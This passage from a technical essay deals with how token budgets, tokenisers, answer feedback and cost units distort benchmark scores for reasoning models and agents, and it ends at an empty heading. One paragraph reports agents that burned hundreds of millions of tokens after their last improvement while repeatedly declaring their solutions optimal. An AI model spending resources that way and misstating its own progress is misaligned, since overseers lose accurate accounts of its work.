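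Their verdict is probably a little too harsh. One of their charts compares the improvements with the spread of R1-Distill's individual runs, but an average over ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run. Random variation in the responses gives FastCuRL's 7.6-point gain on AIME 2024 a standard error of about 2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be sampling luck. STILL-3's 6-point gain is also unlikely to be luck, though the evidence is weaker. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, however, so either gain might not carry over to other problems.

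RL made a bigger difference to models that had not already learned to reason at length. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, scored 19.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 3.3% for its starting model, and 83.9% on MATH-500, compared with 64.6%. But *What Outcome RL Buys* reports that RL also lengthened this model's reasoning, so the extra length accounts for some of these gains.

Tu and colleagues measured the scores of RL models themselves, using the same prompts, grading program and sampling settings for every model, and compared the results with the published scores. They averaged 32 responses per question.

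| Model and benchmark | Published | Retested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3, AIME 2024 | 46.70 | 30.94 | −15.76 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, Minerva | 47.98 | 39.27 | −8.71 |
| STILL-3, AIME 2024 | 39.33 | 31.46 | −7.87 |
| Polaris-7B, AIME 2024 | 72.60 | 66.46 | −6.14 |
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2024 | 43.10 | 38.54 | −4.56 |
| DAPO-32B, AIME 2024 | 50.00 | 51.56 | +1.56 |
| Polaris-7B, AMC 2023 | 89.00 | 93.59 | +4.59 |
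| Nemotron-1.5B, AMC 2023 | 79.29 | 85.70 | +6.41 |

Of the 14 scores compared, eight fell and six rose. The average score fell by about 2 points, and Open-RS3 accounts for half of that drop. Published scores were therefore somewhat too high on average, but a few large drops make the problem look worse than it is.

These changes do not isolate the effect of length, because the original tests differed from the new ones in their prompts, sampling settings, number of responses and sometimes their scoring measure. Tu and colleagues warn that the gaps reflect all of these differences. They also estimate that seeds and sampling settings alone can move an AIME score by 3 to 5 points.

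A model can score below its published result and still improve on its starting model. When retested, DeepScaleR scored 4.6 points below its published result but 7.4 points above its starting model, R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 31.15% under the same conditions. That gain is close to the 8.3 points Hochlehnert and colleagues found. Open-RS3 scored slightly below its starting model. STILL-3 gained 6 points in one of the two re-evaluations and 0.3 in the other.

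### Gains with and without extra length

Both re-evaluations let each model write as much as it normally would within the cap. Tu and colleagues also recorded median response length, so changes in length can be compared with changes in accuracy. The table pairs some of their RL models with the models RL started from, with results on AIME 2024.

| RL model | Starting model | Score before and after | Median tokens before and after |
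|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 31.2% → 38.5% | 16,363 → 9,780 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.6% → 26.7% | 1,201 → 1,032 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | R1-Distill-7B | 53.2% → 66.9% | 13,613 → 15,366 |
| Polaris-4B | Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 72.4% → 79.9% | 14,750 → 28,369 |
| DAPO-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 15.6% → 51.6% | 1,165 → 6,627 |

DeepScaleR's responses became 40% shorter, so longer responses cannot explain its gain, though some of the gain may come from finishing more often within the cap. Skywork-OR1 gained almost 14 points with only 13% more tokens. Polaris-4B gained 7.5 points while nearly doubling its response length, and DAPO-32B's large gain came with almost six times as many tokens. For these last two models, a comparison at each model's normal length cannot show how much training would have added at equal length.

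Liu and colleagues trained Oat-Zero with Dr. GRPO, their method without the length bias. The model apparently gained 11 points with slightly shorter responses, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a gain of about 7 points. But neither re-evaluation found any improvement on AIME 2025.

Some of an RL gain may come from memorised questions. When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each MATH-500 question, it completed the question and gave the correct answer 58% of the time. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release, it never did. RL may therefore have made it easier for the model to retrieve answers it had already seen. Matching token counts cannot rule this out, so a test of an RL gain also needs questions the model has not seen.

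### Why wrong answers are longer

RL models often write longer answers and score higher, but within almost any one model, longer answers are more often wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues found this pattern across six benchmarks, especially above 10,000 tokens. Truncation explains only part of the pattern, because it persists among responses that finished. The pattern was also stronger in RL models than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

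The two facts are compatible because models give longer answers to hard questions and also make more mistakes on them. In a hypothetical example, a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and RL doubles the length of every answer.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average length of right answers | Average length of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1,000 tokens, 90% right | 6,000 tokens, 20% right | 1,909 | 5,444 |
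| After RL | 2,000 tokens, 95% right | 12,000 tokens, 40% right | 4,963 | 11,231 |

Wrong answers are more than twice as long as right ones both before and after RL, but the overall score rises from 55% to 67.5% as the answers get longer. The difference in length between right and wrong answers comes entirely from the mix of questions, so it can't be used to infer the effect of added length.

Researchers can still mistake this pattern for an effect of length. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026), a benchmark of spatial understanding, looked at questions that three models got right without reasoning and wrong with it. Their reasoning on these questions was 12% to 41% longer than average, which the paper attributes to overthinking. That may be right, but questions that a model gets right only sometimes are likely to be harder than average, and that alone would make the reasoning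 longer.

A better comparison uses the same questions for every model. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes a trillion-parameter model, counts tokens only on the AIME problems that all five tested models solved. Ring-Zero averaged 6,368 tokens on them, less than half as many as any other model. This is good evidence that it solves those problems more concisely, but not that it would solve more problems at equal length.

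*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) varies output length during training to measure its effect on accuracy, comparing models with the same training set-up but different methods of length control. Accuracy did not rise steadily with length, although the model's most common answer was correct more often as length increased. Longer reasoning can thus make individual responses less reliable while improving the most common answer, so the best length for a single response may be too short for a majority vote.

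### Whether gains from longer reasoning count

Critics sometimes treat the part of an RL gain that depends on length as inflation, and their best argument is about cost. Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the one-time cost of training the first reasoning models, while responses 30 times as long make every use about 30 times as expensive. Ord also argues that longer reasoning gives a model more time to solve a problem instead of making it more intelligent. On this view, a score that needs 30 times as many tokens is no evidence of better reasoning per token.

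The opposing argument is that using more tokens well is itself a skill. Zhang and colleagues' base model got worse when they made it write "Wait" more often, and voting with eight times as many tokens still left it below the RL model's score. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL gains come largely with longer reasoning, but adds that RL also lets models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of test-time compute, and that these tasks often require more steps.

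*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a model may use more tokens because it uses more on the same task or because it takes on a larger task, which would also cost more if a person did it. It suggests measuring the cost of a model's work as a fraction of what a person's would cost. If a new model does larger tasks at the same fraction, the higher token count isn't a sign of declining efficiency.

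*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, an analysis of METR's data, applies this measure to tasks of about the length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half of the time. Successful attempts cost about 3% as much as human work, with no upward trend across models. This figure excludes the cost of failed attempts, and models probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Still, the result suggests that token use on these tasks has grown more because the tasks are larger than because the models reason wastefully.

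The cost of a given score also tends to fall. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2 costs more per token. The two models differ in many ways, so the saving doesn't show how much RL contributed, but it does mean that a gain that is too expensive today may become affordable.

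Whether "inflation" is a fair description therefore depends on what the starting model could have done with the same number of tokens. In the example at the beginning, the base model gains 6 points from writing longer responses alone, so crediting those points to RL overstates what training achieved. The 11 points that need both training and length are a real result of training, but users get them only if they pay for the longer responses. The remaining 3 points come at no extra cost per answer.

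## Token budgets for agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. It calls a tool, such as a program that runs commands on a computer, reads the result and decides what to do next. A single attempt can take hundreds of calls to the model and tens of millions of tokens, so a cap on each response hardly limits the total. Evaluators therefore set a token budget for the whole attempt. The amount of work this budget allows depends on which tokens they count.

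### What the budget counts

A language model has no memory between calls, so the software resends the history of the attempt at each step. If the evaluator counts input, the same text is counted every time. *TraceLab* (2026) measured this for two coding agents, Claude and Codex. The average Claude step included 194,361 tokens of earlier text, 8,479 tokens of new input and 690 tokens of output. For Codex, the averages were 116,623, 5,283 and 415. Output was about 0.3% of the total for both, so a budget of one million output tokens would allow roughly 300 times as much work as a budget of one million total tokens.

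Total tokens also grow faster than the number of steps, because the model processes the whole history again at each step. Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000 to the history. After 100 steps the history is 205,000 tokens long, but the model has processed a total of 10.4 million input tokens. After 200 steps the total is 40.8 million.

Context compaction slows this growth. When the history reaches a set length, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier steps. If the agent in the example compacts its history to 10,000 tokens whenever it exceeds 130,000, the total for 200 steps falls to about 13.5 million. Compaction also lets an attempt continue past the context window, the most text a model can process at once, though a summary may leave out something the agent needs later. The length that triggers compaction varies between evaluations,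 so the same token budget can allow different numbers of steps. McFadyen and colleagues set it at 130,000 tokens, and *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long business tasks, set it at 200,000.

Many benchmarks limit time or turns instead of tokens. TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, allows 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task. Evaluations of SWE-Bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects, allow 50 to 250 turns. A time limit penalises a model that runs on slow servers, and a turn limit does not restrict how much the model writes in a turn. McFadyen and colleagues converted both limits into token budgets by counting the tokens their own runs had used when each limit would have applied. The limits came to about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro.

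Agents do not always use their full budget. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr of METR gives the example of PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to train a small language model. Several stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. Agents can also keep using tokens after they stop making progress. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, describe a group of agents that made its last improvement to a program after 231 million tokens but kept running until it had used a billion. In 98% of the last 1,500 sessions, the agents called no tools. They repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and waited.

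### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published a study of how scores change when agents get far more tokens than usual. Their six main models were three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. They ran all six on five benchmarks with the same simple agent software. They also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, with ten models on one and five on the other.

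Each model attempted each task five times under each of two test conditions and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, the software reported after each submission whether the answer was correct. In the other, it replied only "Your answer has been saved". To prevent endless loops, the software ended an attempt when another model judged three or more consecutive submissions to be equivalent.

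The score curve credits each attempt with its best submission, from the moment the model made it:

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

where sᵢ is the best score in attempt i, κᵢ is the number of tokens used when the model first reached it, and t is the budget. The benchmark's curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all attempts. On most of the benchmarks sᵢ is simply 1 or 0, but HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, gives partial credit.

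Because of this definition, the curve can never fall. If a model finds a good answer and later replaces it with a worse one, it is still scored on the good one. Such replacements happened most on HealthBench.

The table compares the score at each benchmark's usual budget with the score at the largest budget tested, averaged over the six models. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

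| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
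| AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | – |
| The Last Ones (one long cybersecurity task) | 1 | – | 100 million | – |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure equals fewer than 1.5 of the 12 problems. The gains may also differ from what a published evaluation would miss, because most published evaluations accept one submission, while the scores at the usual budgets here already include resubmissions. For Humanity's Last Exam, the usual limit of 64,000 applies to output tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues apply it to all tokens, which probably makes the starting score a little too low.

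### A gain of 1 point or of 25%

AISI reports in its July 2026 post, *More compute, more capability*, that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The post does not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. Either way, the result is compatible with the small gains on software tasks in the table, which starts at higher budgets. The table starts at 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro, above AISI's whole range, and at 7.3 million for TerminalBench, above most of it.

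For TerminalBench, the lower starting point is closer to common practice. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to the longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. An evaluation with the standard time limits therefore probably misses more than 1.3 points on a typical task.

### When a curve counts as flat

McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a model has stopped improving from the last doubling of its budget:

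g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2),

where y is the score and cap is the largest budget tested. The result is in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call the curve a plateau if g is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the short cybersecurity tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off before 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones mostly kept improving.

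On small benchmarks, a few late successes can satisfy the rule. Each TerminalBench curve is based on 430 attempts, so it counts as rising if just two attempts first succeed in the second half of the budget. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts, one late success is enough. A curve labeled "still improving" can therefore reflect either a steady climb or one lucky run.

A flat curve can also result from the stopping rule. On FrontierMath, 94% of attempts without feedback ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. Only 6% used up the budget, and a higher limit could have helped only those. On TerminalBench, 34% of attempts without feedback ran out of tokens, so the budget mattered much more.

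Scores can also plateau while they are still low. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tested five coding agents on projects that change while the agent is working. Raising the budget from 4 million to 16 million tokens added less than 0.3 points to each agent's score, and the scores were only 7% to 12%.

### Being told that an answer is wrong

With correctness feedback, an attempt ends at the first correct submission and scores a point only if it includes one. As in pass@k, this scoring uses the answer key to select the right answer from a series of tries. However, the tries are not independent, because the model knows which answers have already failed. If a question has five equally plausible answers, one guess is right 20% of the time, and five independent guesses include the right answer 67% of the time. A model that is told after each wrong guess that it was wrong, and never repeats a guess, will always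 find the answer within five guesses. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

Feedback made the biggest difference on that benchmark. Submissions after the first added 25.2 points when the models were told whether they were right, and 9.3 points when they were not told. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

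The condition without feedback also resembles pass@k, because an attempt still gets credit if any of its submissions is correct. When McFadyen and colleagues graded only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct solution kept it.

Allowing many submissions also gives a grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. In a check of 2,186 wrong answers, the model that graded Humanity's Last Exam accepted only one. Even at that rate, it would have about a 5% chance of accepting at least one of 100 wrong submissions. If it accepted 1% of wrong answers, the chance would be 63%.

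Whether feedback is fair depends on the use the score is meant to predict. A programmer with good tests can tell an agent that its code fails, so the score with feedback is realistic. A doctor who asks a model for advice usually can't tell it whether the advice is right, so a score based on the last submission is closer to what the doctor would get.

### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator can give an agent 10 million tokens for one attempt, or 1 million for each of ten attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches by calculating pass@10 for attempts that each had a tenth of the total budget. The table gives success rates at the largest budgets, averaged over the models, and the total budget at which ten short attempts started to do better than one long attempt.

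| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten do better from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

A model answers the first two benchmarks from its own knowledge, so it loses little work by starting again. On the other three, it has to explore files or run calculations first, and ten short attempts repeat that work ten times. The newest models gained least from splitting the token budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

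These figures favour short attempts because pass@10 uses the answer key to pick out the successful one. A long attempt leaves fewer results to choose from, although under this scoring it may also contain many submissions.

*SEAR* (2026), which has agents write programs for robots, suggests splitting a time budget into shorter sessions only when a model can usually achieve its first success within one of them. It compared one long session with the best of three sessions that each had a third of the time, choosing among the three by their scores on separate validation tests. On its hardest tasks, splitting lowered performance by 5 to 24 points for models that usually needed longer than one short session to succeed, and raised it by 1.6 and 2.8 points for two faster models.

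The same trade-off appears at much smaller budgets. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens per task, independent attempts solved 80.0%, and a loop that revised one program in response to feedback solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop solved 93.3% and independent attempts solved 77.8%. Each task accounts for almost seven percentage points, but both gaps are larger than two tasks.

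At very large token budgets, several shorter sessions can again outperform one long session with the same total. Zhang, Ji and colleagues cite *When Agents Slow Down*, a study of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents at first improved faster than independent sampling would have, but fell behind it as the sessions grew longer.

Agents can also spend extra compute within each step, such as by sampling several possible actions and voting on them. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) found that adding samples equally at every step soon stops helping on long tasks. It proposes adding them only where the votes disagree.

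### How the budget changes the trend

Some evaluators summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent can complete with a given chance of success. AISI sets that chance at 80% for its short cybersecurity tasks. It estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths.

A token limit shortens the estimated horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, and found that the tokens required rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. At that rate, a task that takes a person 60 times as long would need about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI also gives an illustration with a steeper rise, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. In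 either case, agents run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The estimated time horizon for frontier models was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Increasing the budget twentyfold made the horizon about seven times as long, with no change to the models.

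The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released in the year before the post, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every three months, but this is only a rough guide because the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

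The 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens is an extrapolation from the fitted curve, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, as AISI noted in an earlier post. With 2.5 million tokens, the models already succeeded on nearly all attempts at the longest tasks. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as saying that without the limit, "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate". The direction of the effect is clear, but there are too few hard tasks to measure its size well at the frontier. The true horizon could be quite different from 14 hours, and longer tasks would help to establish it.

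McFadyen and colleagues compared generations of models, counting a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its attempts solved it. On all six benchmarks they analysed, newer models had more tasks within reach, and on five they also solved those tasks more reliably. The newer models used significantly fewer output tokens on only four. A small budget hides much of this progress because it cuts off attempts at the hard tasks that only the newer models can solve. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

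### Matched budgets or very large ones

To compare two agents, an evaluator should give them the same token budget, counted the same way, and the same rules for compaction, submissions and feedback. This is why AISI has kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress, even though its results show that models can do more with a larger budget. If the limit rose with every new generation of models, the trend would reflect bigger budgets as well as better models. A low limit can also keep a benchmark useful for longer, since the best models would solve nearly every task with a higher one.

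Even when systems are compared at the same token budget, their ranking can change with the size of that budget. Zhang, Ji and colleagues compared their system for automated research with three others on four large programming projects. At 175 million tokens, it trailed the best competitor on all four projects, but at 700 million it led on all four. They ran each system only once per project, so the individual gaps are uncertain. Because rankings can change with the budget, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range.

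Unequal token use does not make a ranking unreliable when the better agent also uses fewer tokens. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit design benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. Giving GLM-5.3 fewer tokens would be unlikely to close the gap.

Judging risk requires a different test, one that shows whether a model can do something dangerous for someone willing to pay for it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could move it past a threshold in a risk assessment. The average attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10, which many people could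 afford. Evaluators pay far more in total because they have to run many tasks several times each.

The March post also proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most tasks, falls as more attempts succeed, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. AISI suggests that choosing the budget where this cost is lowest can maximise what evaluators learn without overspending.

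That rule suits a buyer better than someone assessing risk. If the success rate rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of the budget, as AISI found, then s(x) = b · ln(x/x₀), where x₀ is the budget at which successes begin. If every attempt uses its full budget, cost per success is proportional to x/s(x), which is lowest at x = 2.7·x₀. An evaluator who stopped there would miss the tasks that the model can solve only with a much larger budget. A safer rule is AISI's later idea of a minimum informative budget, at which more compute no longer lets the model solve new tasks.

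### Predicting expensive scores from cheap runs

As with simulated output caps, a finished run already gives the score at every lower budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses this method but warns that it cannot predict scores at higher budgets, so small-budget runs cannot replace large-budget ones. One DeepSeek model appeared to gain almost nothing from a larger budget, but its runs had a low limit to begin with and could not have shown a gain.

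Extending a straight line on a logarithmic axis can overestimate the gains from larger budgets. In *SWE-Shift*, each doubling of the budget up to 4 million tokens added between 0.8 and 2.7 points. At that rate, two more doublings would have added at least 1.6 points, but they added less than 0.3.

Expecting performance to level off can also be wrong. When METR first tested agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, its researchers thought performance would soon level off as they added more attempts. According to joelbkr, it kept rising as they collected more data. Performance within a single attempt did tend to level off over time, but running more attempts and keeping the best continued to produce gains. This is possible because agents can usually see their scores on these tasks. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which introduced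 the task The Last Ones, performance also rose with the logarithm of compute without a plateau, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' later data, two of five models did level off on that task. The oldest model had probably reached the limit of its ability, and the newest had already completed most of the steps.

Small budgets can also understate differences that build up over time. Zhang, Ji and colleagues removed the component of their system that keeps each agent from seeing the others' work. The resulting program was 5 to 11 processor cycles slower when the system ran for an additional 100 million tokens, and 224 cycles slower over a full run of a billion tokens.

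Testing on fewer tasks saves less for agents than for models that give a single response per question. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that choosing tasks of medium difficulty makes agent evaluations 2 to 3.5 times cheaper while preserving the ranking of the agents. Testing on fewer questions can make single-response benchmarks 100 to 200 times cheaper.

AISI is developing methods to forecast results at high budgets, which it lists as an open problem. It suspects that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming and mathematics. If so, a forecast would need to account for the type of task as well as the shape of the early curve.

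## Choosing the unit of compute and the summary measure

Two models with the same token budget may use different amounts of computation, money and time. Suppose model A scores 60% with 10,000 output tokens per question at $10 per million tokens, and model B scores 55% with 4,000 tokens at $40 per million. A uses 20 billion parameters per token and writes 100 tokens per second, while B uses 100 billion parameters and writes 50 tokens per second.

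| Per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 60% | 55% |
| Tokens | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Arithmetic operations | 400 trillion | 800 trillion |
| Money | $0.10 | $0.16 |
| Time | 100 seconds | 80 seconds |

B uses fewer tokens and finishes sooner, but A costs less and needs half as many operations.

### Tokens and tokenisers

Developers use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) concludes that token counts are not a stable unit of length. In its examples, the word *antidisestablishmentarianism* takes between four and nine tokens, depending on the tokeniser.

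Whether tokeniser differences matter depends on the size of the gap in token use between the models. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a benchmark of school examinations, found that token counts for identical prompts differed by less than 9% across its models' tokenisers, while the models' token use differed about fivefold. *OckBench* (2025) ran one model's full outputs through several tokenisers, and the counts varied by at most 10%. A 10% difference can't explain a fivefold gap, but it could change which model comes out ahead in a close comparison.

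Some tokenisers differ by much more. In *Switchcraft* (2026), Qwen-3.5-9B's tokeniser produced about twice as many input tokens as those of the GPT models. The unit can also change between versions of one model. Anthropic warns that the tokeniser it has used since Claude Opus 4.7 may produce up to 35% more tokens for the same text. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the programmer Simon Willison measured a 46% increase on one long prompt, from 5,039 tokens to 7,335. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* reports the same kind of increase in the model's outputs. If the increase is 35%, an output cap of 32,000 tokens holds only as much text as about 23,700 tokens did before.

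When the full text is visible, an evaluator can recount every output with a single tokeniser. This makes the lengths of the texts comparable, but not the compute used to generate them, because each model still runs one forward pass for each of its own tokens.

### Counting hidden reasoning

Many developers hide the reasoning trace, so evaluators have to rely on the token counts those developers report. The hidden tokens usually make up most of the total. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated text in runs with reasoning switched on.

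In 2025, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* checked the reported token counts by dividing visible characters by billed output tokens. Open models returned about 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for unaltered text. Gemini models returned about 1, which suggests a condensed trace. OpenAI's models and most of the Claude models returned about 0.3, and their visible text did not get longer as the reasoning did, so customers saw only a summary.

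Some developers also reported reasoning tokens separately, but these figures were often unreliable. Anthropic's counted the summary instead of the original trace, and some models' reasoning counts exceeded their total output, which is impossible. Nous Research therefore compared models on total output tokens and used the separate figures only when they passed consistency checks. Otherwise it estimated the reasoning in one of two ways:

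- If no trace was available, it subtracted the answer's estimated length: reasoning tokens = output tokens − answer characters / 3.1. With 5,000 billed tokens and an answer of 620 characters, this gives 4,800 reasoning tokens.
- If a trace was available, it divided the output tokens between trace and answer in proportion to their characters. This underestimates the reasoning when the trace is a summary.

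Anthropic has since fixed its count. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the interface now reports the tokens of the original reasoning, which made up 312 of 348 output tokens in one example. Customers still can't verify such figures. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that developers let an independent auditor check cryptographic fingerprints of the hidden tokens, and reports that this can detect inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. Without an audit, total billed output is the safest figure to compare, since it at least determines what the customer pays.

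### Arithmetic operations

For each token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Active parameters are those the model uses for that token, and they may be a small fraction of the total. MIRI lists 117 billion parameters for gpt-oss-120b, of which 5.1 billion are active, and 21 billion for gpt-oss-20b, of which 3.6 billion are active. The larger model therefore needs only about 1.4 times as many of these operations per token. A model also has to relate each new token to the earlier ones, so later tokens in a long trace require more operations.

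Counting operations corrects for tokenisers and model size, but evaluators can rarely do it for commercial models, because most developers do not publish the number of active parameters. Operations are also a poor guide to what a response costs to produce. When a model generates text, the processor usually spends more time reading data from memory than calculating. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, give the data read per generated token as

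ρ = W/n + K,

where W is the size of the model's active weights, n is the number of responses that the processor generates together, and K is the stored context for one response. Suppose W is 8 gigabytes and K is 0.25. A response that runs alone requires 8.25 gigabytes of reading per token, and one in a batch of 32 requires 0.5, although the operations are the same.

Aun and colleagues prove that no measure of a single request can simultaneously add up correctly across requests, stay the same whatever else the server is doing, and exactly match the resources used. An evaluator who wants a repeatable unit therefore has to accept some error in measuring resource use. Their unit fixes the batch size at 32 and expresses every request as a multiple of the work needed to generate one token with Llama-3.1-8B. In their simulations, charging by token count misstated customers' relative resource use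 by a factor of 7.36, which the new unit reduced to 2.39.

### Money and time

Money is the natural unit for a buyer, but the listed price per token is a poor guide to the total cost. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine benchmarks and compared the cost of every pair. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but running it on all nine benchmarks cost $643, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2. On one AIME problem that both solved, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Excluding the cost of reasoning tokens reduced the average number of reversals per benchmark from 6.1 to 1.8. A revised version of the paper, with 12 benchmarks, found reversals in 32% of comparisons.

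These results don't show which model is better value. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues ran each model at one reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. Their most extreme case, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, also appears to compare a model that was reasoning with one that was not.

Prices also reflect profit margins and competition. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much per token as other models to about half as much within two quarters, after DeepSeek released R1. Computing costs can hardly have changed that quickly. The bill can also rise while the price per token stays the same. Claude Sonnet 5 has the same standard price per token as Sonnet 4.6, but Willison notes that the same text takes about 30% more tokens with Sonnet 5.

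For agents, the kind of token matters more than the total. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the token use and cost of a programming agent using Kimi K3 at low effort. Text that the model had already processed, which developers bill at a large discount, made up 89.9% of the tokens but 26.8% of the cost. Output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the cost. The discount varies by model. Anthropic charges 2.5% of its normal input price for already processed text on Claude Fable 5.1 and 5% on Opus 5.5. Evaluators should therefore publish the count of each kind of token, with the prices and the date, so that readers can recalculate the cost later.

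Measuring compute in money makes it possible to include resources other than tokens. In one set of runs by METR, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The experiments the agents ran on rented processors accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a token count would have left out most of what METR spent.

Elapsed time matters to anyone waiting for an answer, but it doesn't reflect the extra compute used by parallel responses. Sixteen simultaneous responses from model A would still take about 100 seconds, or slightly longer if one runs long, but they would use 160,000 tokens and cost $1.60. Time also depends on the service the customer buys. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* describes a fast mode that runs Opus 5 at 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. A time measurement is therefore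 informative only for a particular provider and service level.

### Five ways to summarise a score curve

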